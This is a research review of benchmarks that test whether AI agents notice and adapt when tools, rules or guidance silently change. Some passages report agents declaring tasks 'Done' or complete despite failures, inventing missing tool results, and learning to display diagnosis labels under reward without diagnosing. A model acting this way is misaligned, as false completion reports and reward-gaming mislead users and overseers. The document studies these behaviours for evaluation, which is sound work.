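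Ye's transcripts show that agents can notice a failure without drawing the right conclusion. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro had relied on group A from the start, through both shifts. At turn 41 it tried two of A's tools, wrote "All failed", took a meeting time from the time-zone tool instead, drafted the email and finished with "Done". It did much the same for the next 24 turns. After the same shift, MiMo V2.5 made more calls to A and B but never tried C. It took the failures to mean that there were no free slots and drafted an email asking for other days. Of the five stages from evidence to correction, DeepSeek reached the point of recognizing a mismatch but never looked for its cause, while MiMo identified the wrong cause.

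A clearer error message didn't help much. Ye reran one sequence of shifts with a message that the tool was temporarily unavailable. GPT-5.5's accuracy was .06 with the bare indicator and .05 with the message, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy also hardly changed. However, each model had only four or five runs with the new message. The word "temporarily" may also have misled the agents by giving them a reason to try the same tool again later.

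A different instruction, Ye's adaptive prompt, had a much larger effect on some models. It tells the agent to keep using the tool that succeeded most recently, to switch groups as soon as that tool fails, and to avoid mixing groups in one turn.

| Model | Accuracy without the prompt | Accuracy with the prompt | Turns that missed C, without and with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | .14 | .86 | 18% → 0% |
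| DeepSeek V4 Pro | .38 | .74 | 36% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | .25 | .32 | 61% → 52% |
| MiMo V2.5 | .13 | .15 | 34% → 44% |

The jump from .14 to .86 overstates how much better GPT-5.5 became at noticing shifts. The prompt describes the behavior that the accuracy measure rewards, and much of the gain probably came from GPT-5.5 dropping its extra calls. The last column is better evidence of adaptation. It suggests that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could already find the new group but didn't do so reliably by default. The other two models kept missing it even with an explicit policy to follow.

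In a smaller test of six runs, Ye found that Claude Opus 4.8 missed C on only 1% of turns and sent 97% of its calls to A once A came back. Three of the four main models kept their patterns of behavior in a second harness, so those patterns are not specific to Hermes Agent.

### When only the payoff changes

Ye's agents could see that a call had failed, but in *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) every action returns a payoff, and the agent has to notice that its payoffs have become worse.

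In one task, the agent supervises production and chooses among four ways to handle a work order, from mildest to strongest: keep the current sequence, resequence the work, authorize overtime, or reroute the work elsewhere. Each case comes with eight numbers, such as the remaining hours of labor and the trend in the line's output. Only three of them affect the payoffs, and the agent must find out which ones and in which direction. It faces 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, it may invent up to 16 test cases and see the payoffs for all four actions.

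After batch 5, 6 or 7, the rule changes. A new number replaces one of the three that mattered, and another of the three reverses direction. The prompt tells the agents that the rule may change, but not whether or when it will. It also suggests that they consider more testing if a batch scores much worse than earlier ones. An agent without this warning might well do worse.

Wang and colleagues measured recognition by asking each agent which numbers mattered and in which direction, once just before the change and again at the end. They compared the differences between the two reports with the true change, in which one number always stops mattering, another starts to matter and a third reverses direction. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of reported changes that are real) and recall (the share of real changes that the agent reported).

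In the production task, GPT-6 Sol identified the number that left and the one that replaced it, but missed the reversal. Its precision was 1 and its recall was 2/3, so

F1 = 2 × 1 × (2/3) ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 0.8

GPT-6 Sol had evidence of the reversal. After the change, it tested two cases that differed only in the output trend, which was −1 in one and +1 in the other. From the first case to the second, the payoff for overtime rose from −0.08 to 0.12, while the payoff for resequencing, a milder option, fell from 0.67 to 0.51. A rising trend now favored stronger action, but GPT-6 Sol kept reporting the opposite. For a work order on a line with sharply falling output, it chose the strongest action and received −0.33, when resequencing would have earned 0.50.

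The table gives results for all eight models. On the payoff score, random choices average 0 and perfect choices earn 100. The last column gives the share of episodes in which the agent's two reports were identical even though the rule had changed.

| Model | Payoff score | Change recognition (F1, %) | Identical reports (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 63.7 | 12.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 47.6 | 21.9 |
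| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9 | 44.5 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 37.7 | 25.9 | 54.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6 | 10.3 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 12.3 | 13.8 | 29.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 6.3 | 33.3 |

Across all models, the agent's first and second reports were identical in 36.3% of the 2,037 episodes where it completed both. In these episodes, the agent may have missed the change, or suspected one without working out what it was. A different second report doesn't prove that the agent recognized the change either. Qwen3.5 9B changed its report in about 70% of episodes but recognized little of what had changed, so many of its revisions were probably guesses.

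In the first batch after the rule change, payoffs fell by an average of 26.9 points for the six models that had been doing clearly better than chance. In the last two batches, their payoffs were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. Agents recovered 33.5% of the replacement changes but only 10.8% of the reversals. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because an agent gets credit for a reversal only if it had the direction right both before and after the change.

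When Wang and colleagues removed the rule change, the average payoff score rose by 6.2 points across the six models in their main comparison, or by 5.3 with a seventh model included. The gain was 14.7 points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 12.9 for Qwen3.8 27B, but close to zero for the two weakest models, which hardly learned the first rule. GPT-6 Sol gained only 0.6 points. It tested 99 distinct cases per episode when the rule changed, compared with 57 when it stayed fixed, so it may have limited its losses from the change by investigating more.

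Wang and colleagues found that forcing agents to test cases before every batch did not improve average scores. Leaving earlier cases and payoffs in the agents' context raised scores by about 10 points on average, but Qwen3.8 27B did worse. It rarely repeated old tests in that condition, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it trusted evidence from before the change. A long history can therefore help an agent learn a rule but also lead it to keep using that rule after it has changed.

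### Learning a rule and giving one up

Agents have become much better at learning unstated rules. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with small games that agents must learn to win without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every game and leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

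These scores are weaker evidence about noticing change. An agent has an obvious reason to explore when it starts a new game, but little reason to keep investigating a tool that has worked for 40 turns. A model can also be better at learning a fixed rule than at handling a change. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 67.6 in AdaExploreBench when the rule stayed fixed and 52.9 when it changed. Neither Ye nor Wang and colleagues tested GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so it is still unclear how well the strongest current models notice such changes.

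### Designing a test

To test whether the invoice agent would notice that its "amount" field has switched from dollars to cents, a tester can let the agent bill several clients correctly in dollars, save the session, and continue it from there in three separate branches. The field switches silently in the first branch, stays the same in the second, and switches in the third with an announcement from the tester. The unchanged branch gives a baseline for false alarms and for habits such as GPT-5.5's extra calls. The announced branch shows whether the agent can bill in cents when it knows about the switch.

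A fourth run could start a fresh session in which the field takes cents from the beginning. If the agent makes the same mistake there, the cause is probably its training or the tool's description. If it gets the fresh session right but fails after the silent switch, its earlier successes are the more likely cause. The tester also needs to confirm that the agent had learned the old rule. Without that check, Ye would have counted MiMo's failures as perseveration.

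A single shift is closest to an ordinary software update. Several shifts give more data per run, but after the first one the agent has reason to expect another. A fixed schedule makes the shifts even easier to anticipate because the agent can learn the pattern, so the timing should vary between runs. A tester who uses several shifts should report each period separately. Otherwise, an agent that sends half its calls to the right tool in every period will seem to get worse with each shift.

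The most important choice is how much the feedback reveals about the rule change. The tester can run the same rule change twice, once with an error message and once with "status ok, total 1.20". An agent that recovers only after the error message can find a correction but has trouble noticing that it needs one.

Warning the agent that its tools may change is reasonable if the deployed agent will get the same warning. Otherwise, the warning will probably make the agent look more alert than it would be in deployment. Asking the agent to predict the result of each tool call beforehand would record its assumptions more clearly, but it could have the same effect.

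## Changing the environment in realistic software tasks

Ye's environments and those in AdaExploreBench were built from scratch, so their designers knew every rule. In ordinary software work, an agent that repairs a program or sets up a server relies on many unwritten assumptions, such as that a folder is writable or that a command behaves as its manual describes. A tester can take a task that agents already complete, change the environment so that one of the assumptions they relied on is false, and check whether the agent notices.

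### From a working task to a test

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, automated this method in a program called AGNI. It handles terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands into a computer's text interface and a script grades the final result. Applied to the invoice agent, the procedure would run as follows:

1. Record some successful runs. The agent bills a client for $120 by sending the amount 120.
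2. List what those runs took for granted: the amount is in dollars, the tool is online, the client has a record. Leave out anything the instructions promise, because breaking a promise makes the instructions false.
3. Break one assumption. Here the tester switches the field to cents and leaves the user's request and the grader alone.
4. Replay the old solution and confirm that it fails. A lax grader might still accept it.
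5. Confirm that a new solution works, in this case sending 12000. Then have a capable agent attempt the task without knowing about the change. If it never succeeds, the environment may not contain enough clues.
6. Run the agent under test on three versions: the base version, the changed version, and a disclosed version whose instructions describe the change but not how to deal with it.

In AGNI, GPT-5.5 attempts each task eight times, lists the assumptions, proposes changes and writes the code for them. A change can affect what the agent sees, which commands it has, what it is allowed to do, or how the system responds. GPT-5.5 then attempts the changed task eight times. AGNI keeps the change only if GPT-5.5 succeeds at least once, adapts to the change in every successful attempt, and never tries to cheat the grader.

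Singh and colleagues applied AGNI to three existing task collections. They ended up with 140 pairs of base and changed tasks from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2.

### Changes with and without an error message

Some of AGNI's changes cause failures that come with an error message. In one task, the agent has to start a server in the background, usually with the nohup command. AGNI intercepts nohup with a script that prints "Operation not permitted". In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the log, started the server without nohup and passed. In another, it kept trying launch commands that used nohup and failed the task.

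Other changes are not signalled to the agent. In one task, the agent must count the lines containing words such as ERROR in a set of log files. AGNI stored the logs in a different text encoding, which put an invisible byte between the letters, so an ordinary search returns a count of zero. In one run, GPT-5.5 found the zeros suspicious but repeated similar searches and then reported that the words did not occur. In another, GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes, identified the encoding and reported the correct counts.

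A third kind of change stays hidden until the agent checks its work. In a task to build a login service, a changed setting pointed the program at a missing database file. The program built without errors and failed only when started. One GPT-5.5 run started it, read the error and fixed the problem. Another stopped after confirming that the program file existed, so it never saw any contradiction. It had failed to check, like an invoice agent that moves on after a bare "status ok". Testers should label each change by the evidence it produces, because a single average would mix failures to check with failures to notice.

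### How far scores fall

Singh and colleagues summarize each model with two numbers. If *P* is the percentage of runs that pass, then

adaptation gap = *P*(base) − *P*(changed)

recovery fraction = (*P*(disclosed) − *P*(changed)) ÷ adaptation gap

On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.5 passed 97.0% of base runs and 74.5% of changed runs, an adaptation gap of 22.5 points. Suppose it had passed 90.0% of changed runs when the instructions described the change. Disclosure would have raised the pass rate by 15.5 points, and the recovery fraction would be 15.5 ÷ 22.5, or 69%.

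The table gives the percentage of runs that passed, first on base tasks and then on changed ones. Each model attempted every task five times.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
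| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks than on the base tasks in all three collections. Models that did better on the base tasks did not always do better on the changed ones. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the base tasks but scored more than 12 points below both on the changed tasks.

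The gap can be misleading when base scores differ. Mistral-Large-3 has a smaller gap on Terminal-Bench 2 than GPT-5.5 has on Endless Terminals, but Mistral-Large-3 lost two-thirds of its successes, while GPT-5.5 lost less than a quarter.

These averages don't show how often an ordinary software update would make an agent fail, because AGNI's instructions call for changes that lower the scores of careless agents and rule out changes that an agent could trivially discover or avoid. The results do show that ordinary tasks contain many assumptions that can fail in ways agents handle badly. Singh and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 rate how likely each change was to occur in practice, and it gave 72% of them a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings are weak evidence that the changes are realistic, because GPT-5.5 had also invented the changes.

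In each collection, every model touched the changed component in at least 90% of its runs on changed tasks. Other models therefore rarely avoided the changed parts by working differently from GPT-5.5, whose runs were the source of the assumptions. The tests did not include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which are newer and stronger than any model in the table.

### Noticing the change and finding its cause

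On Endless Terminals, telling agents what had changed closed 71.7% of the adaptation gap on average, with a range of 59.2% to 82.1% across models. The rest of the gap probably remains because a changed task can require more work even when the agent knows what is different.

Disclosure tells the agent both that something changed and what caused it, so the 71.7% doesn't measure how often agents failed to notice the change. Without disclosure, an agent that has read "Operation not permitted" still has to work out that nohup is responsible. A tester could separate failure to notice the change from failure to identify its cause by adding a fourth version, whose instructions say only that something in the environment is unusual.

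To find the point of failure more directly, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the runs on changed tasks and mark the stages each agent reached. Recognition and diagnosis meant much the same as in the five stages from evidence to correction, but a revision counted only if the new method removed or bypassed the obstacle.

| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
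| Diagnosed the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |

The two models recognized changes about equally often, so most of the difference between them arose after recognition. In one run, for example, GPT-OSS-120B had to create one file for each of the three software releases in a table, but a repeated header row produced a fourth file. The agent saw that the count was wrong and blamed a blank line without opening the table. It then tried to delete the extra file but used the wrong name, and declared the task complete with four files still there.

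The revision figure partly measures skill, because failed repairs don't count. Grok-4.20 also retried a failed approach at least once in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. After one retry, Grok-4.20's next step was another retry 45% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5.

Agents did much worse when they revised their strategy without diagnosing the cause. Grok-4.20 passed 64% of the time when it diagnosed the cause and revised its strategy, but 20% when it revised without a diagnosis. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 96% and 68%. Part of this difference may arise because some environment changes are easier both to diagnose and to fix.

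GPT-5.5 ran with high reasoning effort and Grok-4.20 without extended reasoning, which may explain part of the difference between them. Raising the effort from low to high increased GPT-5.4-mini's score on changed tasks from 41.5% to 61.9% and narrowed its gap from 44.0 to 32.6 points. But Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's gap on Endless Terminals was smallest with reasoning off.

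### Tools that change during a session

AGNI makes its changes before the agent starts, so the agent never sees the old behavior in that session. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) changes the tools between tasks to test whether agents give up something they have just learned. Agents use 28 simulated system tools to complete five tasks in a row, such as finding a corrupted log file and submitting its ID. The tools have meaningless names like "fn_3d8a" and equally cryptic inputs and outputs, so agents have to learn what each tool does by calling it.

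Before each new task, a step called drift shuffled the names of seven tools. In other conditions, 15% of valid calls timed out at random, or the agent had to finish some tasks within ten actions of a trigger. In the headline result, the share of sessions in which an agent completed all five tasks fell from 93% with ordinary names to 3% with all the complications at once. The results for the separate conditions show a different pattern.

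| Condition | Mean of 15 models | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 93% | 100% |
| Hidden names | 32% | 100% |
| Hidden names and drift | 23% | 100% |
| Hidden names and random timeouts | 26% | 100% |
| Hidden names and action limits | 19% | 70% |
| Hidden names and all three complications | 3% | 0% |

Hiding the names accounts for 61 of the 90 points, even though nothing changes during those sessions. Drift lowers the mean by only nine more points, but this understates its effect because six of the 15 models completed no hidden-name sessions, so their scores could not fall further. Among the six models that completed at least 45% of the hidden-name sessions, drift lowered the mean from 77% to 57%.

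Claude Sonnet 5 completed every session with drift, so it must have recovered from the changes each time. Recovering took extra actions, bringing the total to 194 per session, compared with 116 when the names stayed fixed. About 2.3 times per task, the model called a tool by a name that was no longer valid.

Weaker models sometimes failed to recover. In one session, Qwen 3.6 27B had successfully used a tool to search for files. After drift, a call to the same tool name returned an empty list in an unfamiliar format. The agent assumed that it had chosen the wrong search pattern and kept calling the tool with new patterns.

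Random timeouts make it harder to tell a temporary fault from a lasting change. When timeouts were the only complication, GPT-5.4 eventually retried 58.6% of the calls that had timed out. With drift and action limits added, it retried only 43.6%, so it gave up more often on tools that still worked.

### Finding a moved tool

Toh and colleagues also asked whether agents recover efficiently. They describe cycle tracing, a method that works because drift reassigns the seven names in a cycle. An example with three tools is enough to illustrate the method.

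| Name | Before drift | After drift |
|---|---|---|
| fn_a | Reads files | Pings a host |
| fn_b | Lists users | Reads files |
| fn_c | Pings a host | Lists users |

An agent that wants to read a file calls fn_a and gets a ping result instead. According to its notes, the ping tool used to be fn_c. Since the ping tool is now fn_a, another tool must have the name fn_c, so the agent calls fn_c next. It gets a list of users, which used to come from fn_b, so it calls fn_b and reads the file after two extra calls. At each step, the agent uses the result to identify the tool it just called, then calls that tool's old name.

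With seven names in the circle, this takes at most six extra calls. Each task needs four of the 28 tools, and the chance that at least one of them has moved is

1 − C(21, 4) ÷ C(28, 4) ≈ 0.71

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tools from *n*. The expected cost is therefore about 0.71 × 6, or 4.25 extra calls per task. Trying the other names at random would take about 14 extra calls to find one moved tool.

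From the second task on, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 23.7 actions per task beyond the minimum of five, and Claude Sonnet 5 used 31.9. Toh and colleagues divide these figures by 4.25, the expected number of actions for cycle tracing, and get ratios of 5.6 and 7.5. But the agents also exceeded the minimum when no names changed. Compared with that condition, changing the names added 18.8 actions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 20.6 for Claude Sonnet 5, or about four to five times the number expected for cycle tracing.

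Gemini 3.1 Pro called the next name in the chain within three actions 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 14.1% of the time, compared with 10.6% by chance. These results are weak evidence that the agents failed to notice the changes. An agent needs a complete record of the old names to trace the cycle, and both agents had used only about three-quarters of the tools by the end of the first task. Real updates also rarely rotate names among tools, so an agent has little reason to look for that pattern.

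Toh and colleagues gave four models a store of notes about tools and procedures, which the models could edit as they worked. With the notes, the share of sessions completed under drift rose by 14 percentage points on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 35% to 60%, although it made slightly more calls to outdated names, perhaps because it had left some of them in its notes.

### When the instructions are out of date

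A software update can also make an agent's manual outdated. In *Beyond Blind Following*, Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of outdated guidance with MIRAGE, a benchmark unrelated to MIRAGE-Bench. Its agents navigate a village, cook meals or play a dungeon game, and receive written guidance along with their goal. In one condition, the guidance was correct until the environment changed, for instance because roadwork blocked the route or a crafting material got a new name. In another, agents received no guidance. The table gives the success rates of three models.

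| Task and model | Correct guidance | Outdated guidance | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, GPT-4.1 mini | 85% | 65% | 30% |
| Navigation, GPT-4o mini | 63% | 24% | 32% |
| Navigation, Qwen3 235B | 58% | 31% | 32% |
| Dungeon game, GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 42% | 16% |
| Dungeon game, GPT-4o mini | 46% | 15% | 10% |
| Dungeon game, Qwen3 235B | 69% | 42% | 8% |

GPT-4o mini did worse at navigation with an outdated guide than with none, which suggests that it kept following directions that no longer worked. GPT-4.1 mini still benefited a lot from the same kind of guide. Its score fell from 85% to 65%, but part of that drop may come from the longer route around an obstacle, since people's scores also fell, from 96% to 78%. The models are old and mostly small, so the design matters more here than the scores. A tester could give the invoice agent an outdated tool definition, a corrected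 one or none, and see whether it does worse with the outdated definition than with none.

GPT-4.1 mini's success rate with outdated directions rose only from 65% to 67% when it could reflect on its failures and try again, for up to three attempts in total. Fu and colleagues point out that most self-reflection methods assume the mistake lies in the agent's own reasoning. An agent with outdated directions has to consider that the directions may be wrong.

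### Training agents to adapt

Ordinary training can make an agent more capable without making it much more adaptable. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on sets of 8,000 terminal tasks. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and becomes more likely to repeat what succeeds. The table gives results on Endless Terminals.

| Training | Base tasks | Changed tasks | Adaptation gap |
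|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 |
| Unchanged tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 |
| Half unchanged, half changed versions of other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 |
| Half unchanged, half changed versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 |
| The same pairs, with a purpose stated for each command | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 |

Adding changed tasks to training more than doubled the success rate on new changed tasks and barely reduced it on base tasks. A 14-billion-parameter version also improved, from 24.6% to 35.5%. On TB-Lite, which supplied no training tasks, the smaller model's score on changed tasks rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%. AGNI produced the changes for both training and testing, so the models may have learned to expect its kind of change.

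Another method, ECHO, used only unchanged tasks but also trained the model to predict what the terminal would print. It reached 26.3% on changed tasks, close to the result of training on changed tasks. Learning to predict a command's output may therefore help a model cope with unexpected output. But ECHO also raised the score on unchanged tasks to 68.7%, so a gap of 42.4 points remained.

The last row of the table adds what Singh and colleagues call meta-actions. Before each command, the agent has to label the command's purpose as execute, inspect, diagnose, revise or verify. Asking the already trained model for these labels at test time raised its score from 29.5% to 32.6%. A model trained with the labels from the start scored 37.9%.

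Rewarding behavior associated with the labels worked less well. In one test, the agent received a reward for trying new fixes after a failure if it had first used the "diagnose" or "revise" label. It then used one of these labels soon after 88.2% of failures, up from 31.5%, but more of its commands failed and its score on changed tasks dropped to 25.1%. A second reward encouraged a final check. Agents checked their work far more often, but they declared the task finished in only 0.3% of runs, and the score hardly changed. Agents can evidently learn to show signs of diagnosis without diagnosing anything, so a tester shouldn't treat such labels as proof that an agent has diagnosed a failure.

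The training method also matters. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B to look up places, phone numbers and ticket prices with tools. One copy learned by imitating correct runs (supervised fine-tuning) and the other by reinforcement learning. In tests with three different tools, the tool rejected the agent's parameter and gave a new one, with messages such as "ID 1024 is deprecated, use ID 2048".

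| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy after a new parameter (three tools) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.3% | 30.5%, 29.1%, 28.9% |
| Supervised | 82.3% | 58.2%, 58.6%, 56.0% |
| Reinforcement-trained | 91.4% | 68.5%, 91.4%, 91.4% |

The original model was bad at the task, but the announcement didn't make it worse. Supervised training evidently taught the model to answer correctly under normal conditions and to ignore such messages. Lv and colleagues suggest this happened because every tool result in the training examples confirmed that the previous step had worked. When a tool returned a message directing the supervised agent to a different tool, the agent sometimes treated the message as a success and invented the missing result.

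The reinforcement-trained model did much better here, but its advantage was mainly in following explicit corrections like the one in this message. When the tools instead returned an empty value without explanation, its accuracy fell by 22 to 41 points, about as much as the supervised model's, which fell by 20 to 36.

Lv and colleagues recovered much of the lost performance by adding disturbed runs to the supervised training data. These runs included tool results that announced a change, each followed by a correct response. The added training removed most of the accuracy loss when a tool redirected the agent to another tool. The training disturbances were of the same general kind as those in the test, so it is unclear how much the training would help with unfamiliar changes.

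### Timing, solvability and judges

When to make a change depends on where the agent's expectation comes from. If it comes from training or a manual, the tester can make the change before the task, as AGNI does. Every run then starts from the same state, so runs are easy to repeat. If the expectation comes from earlier successes, the tester has to make the change after them. It is safest to do this between tasks, because a change during a task may come after the agent has finished using the affected tool. For a change during a task, an event such as the third successful invoice is a better trigger than a set time, because agents work at different speeds.

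AGNI's checks establish that each changed task is solvable, but they also affect the results. AGNI drops a change if GPT-5.5 fails all eight attempts, which removes the cases that would be hardest for GPT-5.5 itself. It also drops a change if GPT-5.5 sometimes succeeds without adapting, which removes easy cases. Having people attempt the tasks provides an independent check, but a small group can measure difficulty only roughly. For example, the five people who tried MIRAGE's tasks did better at the dungeon game with outdated guidance (78%) than with correct guidance (61%).

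The change must also not break the grader. One AGNI task asks the agent to repair pip, the program that installs Python packages, after a hidden setting stops it from finding any. When one agent left that setting in place, the grader's setup also failed, and its tests never ran. That agent had already failed the task, but the same fault could cause a correct solution to be marked as a failure in another task. Running the grader outside the changed environment avoids this problem.

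Unsolvable tasks are useful for testing whether an agent stops and reports that it can't finish, but they need a separate score. The supervised model in Lv and colleagues' study almost never declined to answer when a necessary tool had permanently failed, but it declined in more than 97% of cases after training that included examples of such failures. A tester who trains an agent this way should also check that it doesn't give up on solvable tasks.

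Scripts decided whether AGNI's agents passed, so the adaptation gaps don't depend on a model's judgment, but the stage percentages depend on GPT-5.5, which judged its own runs among others. It also saw a description of the change and the final grade, which could have led it to read a vague remark as a diagnosis. It was told to rely only on visible evidence, and its verdicts fit the scripted grades fairly well. On changed tasks, GPT-5.5 kept 77% of its base score and Grok-4.20 kept 49%, close to the rates at which the judge labeled their strategies as revised. That agreement doesn't validate the diagnosis labels, and Kraishan's human coder and judge model often disagreed on a similar question. A tester should therefore have people label a sample of runs without seeing the final grades, and compare their labels with the judge's.

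## Agents that see contrary evidence and carry on

In AGNI's tests, Grok-4.20 recognized about as many changes as GPT-5.5 but adapted to far fewer of them. An agent can evidently carry on as before even with contrary evidence in its context. An agent that never received the evidence will behave the same way, so a tester has to distinguish between the two cases.

### Counting only the agents that met the evidence

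One method is to leave out every run in which the evidence didn't reach the agent:

use rate = runs that used the evidence ÷ runs that received it

Suppose the invoice tool returns a total only on request, and 60 of 100 agents request it while the other 40 fail to check. If 15 of the 60 correct the invoice, the success rate among all 100 agents is 15%, but the use rate among those that saw the total is 25%.

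In ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues calculate the recovery rate using only runs that encountered the planted fault. When several tools can do the same job, they plant the fault in whichever one the agent calls first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck. The table shows the percentage of all tasks completed with a standard prompt and with one that warned about tool failures.

| Model and prompt | No fault | Signalled, passing | Signalled, lasting | Unsignalled, passing | Unsignalled, lasting |
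|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 77 | 49 | 27 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76 | 76 | 40 | 28 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | 71 | 60 | 30 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 69 | 65 | 43 | 43 | 34 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, standard | 57 | 37 | 23 | 10 | 7 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, warned | 56 | 44 | 25 | 9 | 9 |

Without the warning, no model in the table completed more than a tenth of the tasks with unsignalled faults. The warning greatly helped Claude and Gemini and hardly changed their scores on fault-free tasks, so they could often detect a bad result when they had reason to look. Claude Sonnet 4.6's recovery rate rose from 7.1% to 26.6% in runs that encountered a lasting unsignalled fault. MiniMax-M2.7 barely improved on these faults.

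In MIRAGE-Bench, Zhang and colleagues freeze a run just after the contrary evidence arrives, give the model the whole context up to that point and ask for one action. In one setting, a click or command has failed to change the page as the agent intended, and the context contains enough evidence to show this. A judge model, o4-mini, classified each action as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated, where a hallucinated action is based on a false picture of the page. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hallucinated in 20.5% of these tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 26.9%, GPT-4o in 38.5% and Llama 3.3 70B in 56.4%. The judge agreed with human labels on about 76% of a sample from the whole benchmark. The hallucination rates are much higher than an average step would produce, because Zhang and colleagues picked moments that tend to mislead agents. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

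### Plans that run past the evidence

Sometimes an agent reads the evidence too late because of its own plan. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of planning a route through rooms whose connections the agent can't see in advance. A conservative agent plans only as far as its observations allow. An aggressive agent makes assumptions about the missing connections, plans all the way to the goal, and replans only when the environment rejects an action.

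Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek Flash and Qwen3.8 27B had similar success rates whether the agents were aggressive or conservative, but the aggressive agents made far more failed attempts. When they had statistics about the layout, such as that one room lies east of another 86% of the time, the aggressive agents needed about 40% fewer model calls than the conservative ones. They also treated these statistics almost as facts. Every statistic they received was accurate, so it is unknown how much trusting a false one would hurt performance.

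The experimenters set the rule that the model replans only after a rejection, so the study doesn't show that models won't abandon a plan. It does identify a risk in any harness that runs a long plan without calling the model between steps. If the invoice agent queues five invoices, all five may return "status ok, total 1.20" before the model reads any of the results.

Checking progress after each part of a plan reduces the risk that an agent carries on despite contrary evidence. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) had a judge model decide whether a web agent had reached each subgoal, and let the agent replan once if it repeatedly failed to reach one. This improved task success with all three small models they tested.

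### A solution in plain view

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested whether agents use helpful information they were not looking for. Their method, solution injection, puts a complete solution to the task into the agent's environment. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the working directory. In AppWorld, where agents handle everyday jobs such as managing email, it was a command whose help text included the phrase "returns the complete solution to this task".

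A solution counted as discovered if the file or command appeared in the agent's context, and as used if the agent then referred to it in any command, even just to read it. Each cell below gives the percentage of runs in which the agent discovered the solution, the percentage in which it used the solution, and the use rate among runs with a discovery.

| Model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Verified | AppWorld |
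|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81 / 37 / 46 | 98 / 17 / 18 | 98 / 0.5 / 0.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 79 / 50 / 63 | 53 / 6 / 11 | 100 / 0.3 / 0.3 |
| Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned | 80 / 50 / 63 | 94 / 15 / 16 | 91 / 6 / 7 |

Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents ignore the solutions they discover in most runs. That holds for SWE-Bench and AppWorld, but on Terminal-Bench two of the three models used the solution in 63% of the runs in which they discovered it. Behavior also varied between runs. On 82.5% of Terminal-Bench tasks, gpt-oss-120b used the solution file at least once in ten attempts, so it did not consistently ignore such files.

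Four factors affected how often agents used what they had seen:

- **Reasoning effort.** On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b's use rate among runs that discovered the file rose from 18% at low effort to 37% at medium and 46% at high. On AppWorld it stayed near zero at every level.
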